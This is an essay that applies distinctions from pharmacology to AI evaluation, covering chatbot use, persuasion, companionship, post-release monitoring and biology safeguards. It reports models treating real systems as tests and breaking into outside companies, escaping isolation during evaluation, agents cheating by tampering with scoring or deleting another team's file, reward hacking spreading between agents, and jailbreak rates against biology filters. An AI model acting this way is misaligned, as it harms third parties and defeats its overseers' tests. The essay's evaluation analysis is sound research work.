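A joint model would need to include how often the model treats a job as a test, and how it behaves when it does and when it doesn't. The evaluator could look for comments about testing in the model's written reasoning, but the model might recognise a test without mentioning it. If the model recognised every test, the 10% figure would never appear in the results, however many tests the evaluator ran. The evaluator would need tests that the model can't distinguish from real work, or records of real work.

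Joint modelling is therefore least dependable when capability and exposure influence each other. Even a good estimate of how often a model recognises tests may not apply to its successor, or to the same model once it has a search tool that can check whether a company exists.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. We can't tell from the incidents alone whether the models would have stopped if they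 had accepted that evidence.

Meta and Google also confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN covered Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and *The Indian Express* covered Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

In these cases, the test itself was an exposure. Unlike participants in a drug trial, the companies in these incidents had not agreed to take part. Better statistics would not have protected them. Before a test begins, evaluators have to check what the model can reach, even if the test is meant only to measure capability.

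## What does a deployment expose its users to?

In the medical trials, users mattered mainly because they affected whether a model's correct answers reached a decision. But talking to an AI can also change the person, for example by shifting an opinion or easing loneliness. In the "person" reading of the analogy, the AI's output is the drug, the user is the body, and these changes are the drug's effect. To predict them, an evaluator needs to know which model and mode people get by default, how often they use it and for what, and which safeguards shape the replies. All of these vary between people, so the evaluator needs more than an average.

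### Typical users and heavy users

Population pharmacokinetics deals with this kind of variation. It fits one model to data from many patients and estimates how much they differ as well as what is typical. A common formula for clearance is:

clearance of patient i = typical clearance × exp(η_i)

Here η_i is how far the patient is from the typical value on a logarithmic scale, and the standard deviation of η measures how much patients differ. If the typical clearance is 5 litres per hour and the standard deviation is 0.3, about 95% of patients have a clearance between 2.8 and 9 litres per hour. At the same dose, a patient with a clearance of 2.8 litres per hour would have 1.8 times the typical patient's concentration.

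If η follows a normal distribution, clearance follows a lognormal one, which has a long tail of high values. Chatbot use may have a similar shape but vary more, because people choose how much they use it. Suppose the median person uses a chatbot for one hour a week and the logarithm of weekly hours has a standard deviation of 1. The mean is then exp(0.5), or about 1.65 hours.

| Group | Weekly use | Share of everyone's use |
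|---|---|---|
| Lightest half | Less than 1 hour | 16% |
| Heaviest 10% | More than 3.6 hours | 39% |
| Heaviest 5% | More than 5.2 hours | 26% |
| Heaviest 1% | More than 10.2 hours | 9% |

A test of typical use would miss the heaviest 1% of users, who use the chatbot more than ten times as much as the median person. These people suffer only 9% of the harm if it rises in proportion to use, but nearly all of it if it begins at ten hours of use a week.

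OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* reports that the typical power user uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the typical user. Reasoning tokens are the text a model generates while working out an answer. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, power users are those above the 95th percentile and the typical user is the median paying one. The reported ratio is close to that in the lognormal example, where the middle person in the heaviest 5% uses 7.1 times the median. However, reasoning tokens measure how much work the model does, and most of them never reach the user, so hours of conversation could be distributed differently.

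Trials may include a narrower range of use than deployments do. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 who finished averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65, about five times the mean. In the lognormal example, the heaviest of 981 people would typically use about 15 times the mean. A daily target probably makes people's use more alike.

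### Which model do people get, and what for?

At least 90% of ChatGPT users don't pay, according to the analyst Benedict Evans (quoted in Willison, 2026), so they get whatever the free version provides. Different models can affect users differently. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. A test of a company's best model may therefore be a poor guide to what its free users receive.

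OpenAI has also studied a sample of 1.5 million conversations to learn what people use ChatGPT for. Gizmodo reports that the share of use unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* extends to September 2026 but covers only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves.

The gap in AI use between firms is growing quickly. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the tenth of firms that used AI most in June 2026 generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. An evaluator who relied on the January figure in June would have greatly underestimated the gap.

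Anthropic's "observed exposure" measure for jobs combines what models can do with recorded use. It starts with existing ratings of whether a task is feasible, meaning that a language model could make it at least twice as fast. A feasible task counts as covered if Anthropic's records show enough people using Claude for it at work. Automated use gets full weight, while use that assists a worker gets half. In computer and mathematical jobs, 94% of tasks were feasible, but observed exposure was 33%.

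Dividing 33 by 94 would not give the share of AI's ability that reaches these jobs, because the half weight lowers the figure even where workers use AI constantly, and tasks done with another company's model count as unused. Recorded use still seems to add information beyond the feasibility ratings. Official forecasts of job growth were slightly lower for occupations with higher observed exposure, but showed no such relationship with the feasibility ratings alone.

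For companionship, researchers have better data on what people receive. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33% had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users had turned to general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The median 2025 model matched a steering strength of 0.28 in their trial, where 0 was the unmodified model and 1 the warmest version. Evaluators can therefore compare ordinary products with the doses in the trial.

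Safeguards can change what people receive even when they ask for the same thing. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models discussed conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans and could substantially raise or lower belief in them, depending on the models' instructions. Telling a model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for a conspiracy, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for one.

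Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten models with simulated teenagers and adults. The models avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the evaluations that tested for harm, but these conversations were written to provoke problems. If only one real conversation in 1,000 resembled them, a similar failure rate would produce about one harmful reply in every 2,000 conversations. To estimate users' exposure, an evaluator needs to know both the failure rate and how often such conversations occur.

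### Does more persuasion change more minds?

In a drug trial, researchers estimate a dose–response curve by giving different people different doses and comparing the results. Persuasion experiments are similar in some ways. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters across 18,978 conversations. They attribute this mainly to the amount of information AI can supply quickly. When they limited the AI to human speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it. This suggests that the dose of information matters, although the limits changed speed and length together.

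*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares people who had no conversation with a model, people who had an ordinary informational one, and people who talked to a model instructed to argue for a side. The ordinary conversation had no detectable effect, while the explicit argument had a large and statistically significant one. With only three conditions, it is unclear how the effect changes between them.

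Outside such experiments, people seldom use a chatbot in order to be persuaded. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more realistic form of exposure by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

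Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation.

The small covert effect has at least two possible explanations. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use an older distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. This is close to the distinction between exposure and effect:

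average change = share who receive the argument × average change among those who do

If only 5% of people had raised the topic, and the chatbot had then moved them by 21 points, the average change would be about 1 point. The average would be the same if everyone had received the argument and it had barely moved anyone. An election campaign that got people talking about the policy could make the chatbot far more influential in the first case, but more exposure might do little in the second. Counting how often the chatbot made its argument to each person would help tell the two cases apart.

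Timing could also affect the comparison, since persuasion fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, 8 or 9 would remain, still far more than 1.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that strong experimental results have not carried over to the real world. The covert trial supports this for ordinary use, but a campaign that hid its use of AI might leave little evidence.

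### Companionship and wellbeing

The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives the clearest dose–response curves, because the researchers assigned the strength of the chatbot's warmth at random. Attachment, like appeal, peaked at a steering strength of 0.5 and was lower at 1. The Emax formula can't describe this pattern, because in that formula the effect levels off as the dose rises but never falls.

The response also changed with repetition. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. This narrowing resembles tolerance, but sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the warmer versions.

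Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so a large average effect is unlikely for conversations of 5 to 10 minutes each weekday. The trial can't rule out harm to people who talk for hours.

Averages also hide differences between users. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. The pattern is a possible warning sign but does not amount to a diagnosis. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that a review of 12 studies found they did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

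The evidence on time spent is harder to interpret. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier and socialised less. The researchers randomised the chatbot's mode and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but if someone's life got worse during the month, that might have made them both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot.

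At equal amounts of use, people with a voice chatbot were less lonely than those with a text chatbot. But comparing people with equal use partly undoes the randomisation, because the type of chatbot affected how much people used it. Use averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the more engaging voice, so someone who spent six minutes a day with the text chatbot was keener than most of that group, while someone who spent six minutes with the engaging voice was typical.

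Longer studies also suggest that chatbot use and loneliness influence each other. An article on an app company's website, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. More chatbot use predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. In shorter experiments, by contrast, a session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did.

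SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest wellbeing. Unhappy people may have more to confide, so this association doesn't show how much of the unhappiness the companions caused.

### What is a dose of conversation?

An hour with a chatbot may be spent on a recipe or on a failing marriage, so it is not a standard dose in the way a milligram of paracetamol is. Counting messages is no better, because people may type several questions in one message but ask them one at a time when speaking. Fang and colleagues measured minutes for this reason.

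Ranking doses by minutes of use can still put them in the wrong order. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on the conversations from the same trial to detect emotional cues in the chatbot's messages, such as pet names and personal questions. The classifiers found these cues more often with text than with either voice mode, although text users spent the least time. If these cues affect people, the group with the fewest minutes may have received the most concentrated dose.

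An evaluator could instead measure the dose of one specified behaviour:

dose of a behaviour = messages received × share of messages that contain it

Suppose one user receives 200 messages a week from a chatbot, mostly about programming, and 1% of them are flattering. Another receives 40 a week about his short stories, and 30% are flattering. His weekly dose of flattery is 12 messages and hers is 2, so he receives six times as much even though she uses the chatbot five times as much.

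This definition also increases the variation between people. Suppose the number of messages and the share with the behaviour are independent and lognormal, each with a log standard deviation of 1. The log standard deviation of the dose is then about 1.41, and the top 1% of people receive more than about 27 times the median dose. This is only an approximation, because a real share can't exceed 100%.

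Real data show a similar concentration. Phang and colleagues found that most of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

Even this measure treats every flattering message as equally strong. "Nice idea" may matter much more to someone deciding whether to leave a job than to a programmer. The user also helps determine the dose, because a person who asks for praise will probably get more of it. Kirk and colleagues avoided part of the problem by running a trial that varied a specified behaviour while holding conversation time roughly constant.

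### Monitoring after release

Drug trials are often too small to detect rare side effects, so regulators continue to collect reports after a drug goes on sale. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no cases. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so a harm that affected one in 10,000 of them could still reach more than 40,000 people.

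Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, treat monitoring as the last of three phases, after testing the base model and the product. The researchers, most of them at Google, argue that user complaints alone are unlikely to be enough. People also change their prompts as they gain experience, so a test set may stop resembling real use. Ideally, monitoring would include health outcomes, but a hospital may hold those records while the developer holds the conversations.

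Rare problems are easier to detect when evaluators combine data from related tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes grouping hospital tasks by the ability they need, such as summarising. Suppose a hospital averages four omissions a month in each of three kinds of summary, then finds seven in each. If nothing had changed, a given kind of summary would still have seven or more omissions in about 11% of months, but the three kinds together would have 21 or more in only about 1%.

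Detecting a problem doesn't establish its cause. Kellogg and colleagues distinguish intrinsic factors, such as the model's reasoning, from extrinsic ones, such as how people supervise it. In their example, the omissions occur when the records are too long. The hospital can fix this by shortening the input, without changing the model's weights or deciding how much of the problem to blame on the model.

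A change in who uses a product can look like a change in the model. Suppose heavy users report harm at a rate of 5 per 10,000 and light users at 1 per 10,000. If heavy users rise from 10% to 35% of the total, the overall rate rises from 1.4 to 2.4 per 10,000, even if the model stays the same. Comparing rates within each group would reveal this, but it would not help with changes that nobody recorded. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether users whose conversations became more emotional were responding to the model or to events in their lives.

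A company could learn more by giving a new version to a randomly chosen half of its users first. If reports of harm rose only in that half, the update would be the likely cause, but the harm could come from the weights, a new system prompt or a changed filter. Testing those separately would require more groups. Phang and colleagues argue that people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, so the results would describe only those who agreed. Outside researchers have even less control, because they may not know when a company has changed its model.

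## Do other distinctions do the job better?

Other fields besides pharmacology separate what something can do from what happens when people use it. Doctors distinguish efficacy from effectiveness, toxicologists distinguish hazard from exposure, and European regulators distinguish the capabilities, propensities and affordances of an AI model. An evaluator could apply any of these distinctions to a model that is strong in biology and that a company sells to the public with safety filters.

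OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is a real example. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes independent tests of several versions that shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. In the public product, classifiers block dangerous requests about biology, and the model itself should also refuse them. One test measured whether an AI agent could get round the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

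| Version | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Both layers on | 100% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Both layers off | 0% |

With both layers off, the agent scored 69.8%. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test when their classifiers were off, so the 2.1% meant that the model's own refusals had almost disappeared. The model sometimes swapped the dangerous DNA sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, but that help might still work on the dangerous sequence. OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the problem.

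### Efficacy and effectiveness

In medical research, efficacy is how well a treatment works in ideal trial conditions, with carefully selected patients who take every dose. Effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary care, where patients may have other illnesses and miss doses. (Efficacy in this sense is a result in patients, so it differs from operational efficacy, the τ of receptor theory.)

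Suppose the biology model raises success on a harmless laboratory-planning task by 30 percentage points when trained biologists use it with every tool and no filters, but by only 6 points among ordinary customers. Its efficacy is 30 points and its effectiveness is 6. Both numbers are trial results under stated conditions, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide what the model could do apart from any setup, or know the whole dose, as bioavailability requires.

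The disadvantage is that the two results don't show what happened to the other 24 points. Filters may have blocked harmless questions, or customers may have left out details or ignored good advice. Each cause needs a different remedy. SecureBio's refusal rates have the same problem. With both layers on, the product refused 100% of requests whether or not the model's own refusals worked, and the difference appeared only with the classifiers off. Switching them off is closer to a pharmacologist's use of an injection.

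Effectiveness can also change after launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests with 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Most models' results were flat between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. A biology student might have found it much more useful in November. The score alone can't show whether the weights or a filter changed.

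Some published scores are closer to efficacy but are easy to mistake for effectiveness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a virology test on which experts scored 21.6%, but SecureBio left out any questions the model refused, much like a trial that counts only the patients who took the drug. Four versions with different safeguards therefore all scored between about 59% and 62%. If a filter blocked 90% of the questions, and those were no harder than the rest, a user would get correct answers to only about 6% of the test.

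Effectiveness is a poor guide to misuse because few customers want to cause harm, so a trial can miss them, just as a drug trial can miss a rare side effect.

### Hazard and exposure

Toxicologists call a substance's potential to cause harm its hazard. Exposure is how much contact people have with it, how often and for how long. Risk depends on both. Locking bleach in a cupboard lowers the risk to a child by reducing exposure, though the bleach is just as hazardous as before. This kind of exposure begins outside the body, whereas in pharmacokinetics exposure is the amount that reaches the blood.

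For the biology model, the hazard is what it can do with its safeguards off. Filters, access rules and the number of users determine the exposure. The EU AI Act combines hazard and exposure in a similar way. Under its Recital 110, systemic risks, such as major accidents and serious harm to public health, increase with both a model's capabilities and its reach.

The security startup Gray Swan measures one part of exposure, which is how often safeguards fail under attack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives results for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past safeguards. On requests for help with biological weapons, a single attempt succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and against Google's Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent:

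chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 attempts would be 44% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker may learn from failures, which would raise the chance, or the company may close the account, which would lower it. One harmful answer may also be far from enough to build a working weapon. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes a review of how far such evaluations are from estimates of real-world risk.

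Groups other than the public may also have access to a model. Constantin (2026), *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports an 11-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards. Even a perfect test of the filters on the public product would not have covered those contractor chats.

The distinction between hazard and exposure suits decisions about release. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, and the company can't take the weights back. It then has little control over exposure, so the decision to publish depends mainly on the hazard. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can accept a greater hazard, because it can block requests and withdraw access later.

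However, this approach usually treats hazard as a fixed property of the substance. A model's hazard can rise after release if someone fine-tunes it or builds a better scaffold. A hazard rating for a model would therefore need a date and a list of the tools and compute it assumes, much as a capability score does.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the chapter on safety and security concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. It sorts the sources of systemic risk into three groups:

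- **Capabilities** include skills relevant to biological weapons, hacking, manipulation, long-term planning and the use of tools.
- **Propensities** are "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". Examples are deception, discriminatory bias and acting without regard to the law.
- **Affordances and other sources** cover the model's configuration and the context of its release, such as access to tools and computing power, the level of human oversight and the number of users.

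In SecureBio's test, the 69.8% score measures a capability and the 2.1% refusal rate measures a propensity. The classifiers fit none of the three groups because the Code treats filters as safety mitigations, though how easily an attacker could remove them counts as an affordance.

PK/PD has no counterpart to propensity. An AI agent often has several ways to finish a job, some of them forbidden, and its skill at each doesn't determine which one it will take. The nearest idea in pharmacology is selectivity. A drug that binds to several kinds of receptor may produce side effects as well as the intended effect, but its concentration and its affinity and efficacy at each receptor are enough to predict both. An evaluator who knows how well a model could do a task, and how much of that ability reaches the task, still can't predict whether the model will cheat.

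Gray Swan's results show how much this can vary. Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

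| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest publicly available models, so its low rate of cheating probably isn't due to not knowing how. The three Google models also differ greatly from one another. The figures are averages over the scenarios, so they don't show which scenarios the models cheated in. A model that always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 8.0%, the same as Gemini 4 Neon.

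Capability and propensity can be combined in a simple formula:

rate of harmful acts = share of jobs where the model attempts one × share of attempts that succeed

A model that attempts a break-in on 2% of jobs and succeeds in 90% of its attempts will break in on 1.8% of jobs. A model that attempts one on 60% of jobs and succeeds in 3% of its attempts will break in just as often. Better tools could make the second model far more dangerous, but could hardly raise the first model's success rate. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability depends on a similar separation between trying and succeeding. The Decoder reports a related warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that a constant rate of cheating could do more harm as models become more capable.

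Propensity also depends on the deployment. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three prompts. The strictest prompt reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Gray Swan's percentages may therefore be a poor guide to how the same models behave in teams.

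Cheating can also distort measurements of capability. With the ordinary prompt, the models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. An evaluator who looked only at the pass rate would have attributed the difference to hacking skill.

The Code's groups have drawbacks of their own. The third group includes tools, customers, attackers' motives and the vulnerability of society, which need very different responses. The boundaries are also blurred. The Code lists poor reliability as a propensity, but an evaluator who measures capability by success rates would count it as a lack of capability. And sorting the sources of risk into groups doesn't show how much each contributes.

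### What the Code requires of elicitation

Companies that sign the Code promise to use state-of-the-art elicitation so that tests don't miss a model's abilities and the model can't deliberately underperform. They can do this by adjusting compute, scaffolds, tools and prompts, and by fine-tuning the model.

Tests under the Code must match at least two kinds of setup: the elicitation that relevant attackers could achieve, and the expected use of the model, including the products it will be part of. For the biology model, the company would have to test both what a skilled and hostile group could get from it and how it behaves inside the planned app. Because the Code specifies whose setup the test should match, it does not have to define a capability that belongs to the weights alone.

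Signatories must also test their safeguards under attack and estimate how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. Their reports to regulators must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. They must also allow a safety margin in case a test missed some of a model's ability or someone gets around a filter.

Good elicitation takes time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 calendar days after first receiving the model, and a week after receiving the updated versions. OpenAI may have spent longer on its own tests, and SecureBio doesn't present its work as an evaluation under the Code. Even so, outside testers are more likely to underestimate a model when they have little time.

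### Comparing the four distinctions

| Distinction | What it separates | What it hides | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PK and PD | How much gets through, and what that amount does | What a model tends to do | Why did the deployment deliver so little? |
| Efficacy and effectiveness | Results in ideal conditions and in ordinary use | Where the loss occurs, and rare malicious users | Does the product help its customers? |
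| Hazard and exposure | Potential for harm, and people's contact with it | How tools and scaffolds change the hazard | Who should have access to the model? |
| Capability, propensity and affordance | What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its setting allows | How much each contributes | What could go wrong, and what should the developer test? |

Evaluators can use more than one of these distinctions. For example, a company could find that its product has low effectiveness and then use the PK/PD distinction to look for the cause.

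### How companies judge capability and safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy each link the danger a model poses to the safeguards it needs. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, lists new thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research.

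In September, OpenAI applied its framework to Astra's hacking skills and judged, in *Path to Astra*, that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold. This means that, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This judgement about capability led to a requirement for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has separate chapters for capabilities and safeguards.

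Anthropic's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning harmful goals or behaviour of their own, is closer to the Code's scheme. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from lesser forms of misalignment. These three claims correspond roughly to capability, propensity and affordance. They aren't independent, though, because a model with hidden hacking skills might also be better at evading monitoring. A mistake about capability would therefore weaken the argument about safeguards.

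Anthropic tests its filters separately. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that searches for jailbreaks against the company's biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic compared the system's findings with those of outsiders who competed for rewards between April and September 2026.

Testing a model without its full safeguards carries its own risks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an evaluation in which the company reduced the safeguards on its models to measure their full hacking abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

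### Which half does each decision need?

A company deciding whether to publish the biology model's weights needs to measure the model's capability under the best elicitation that attackers could plausibly manage. The success rate of jailbreaks against its filters is irrelevant to that decision. If the company sells access to the public instead, it needs the capability result to determine how good the safeguards have to be, and attacks on the finished product to test whether they are good enough.

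SecureBio points out that a company might switch off the classifiers for approved researchers, which would make the model's own refusals more important. The choice between a version that refuses 2.1% of dangerous requests and one that refuses all of them would then depend on whom the company approves and what their work requires.

When a company uses its own model internally, the model's tendencies and what it can access matter more than filters designed for the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore describes different protections for each stage: sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse after release.

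A university buying the model for its students mainly needs to know its effectiveness, including how often the filters block harmless questions. High scores from a version without filters would not show that.

Updates raise the same issue. If the company changes only its classifiers, it can keep the old capability results and repeat the attacks on the product. If it retrains the model to refuse more requests, it should repeat both the capability tests and the attacks, because the weights have changed.
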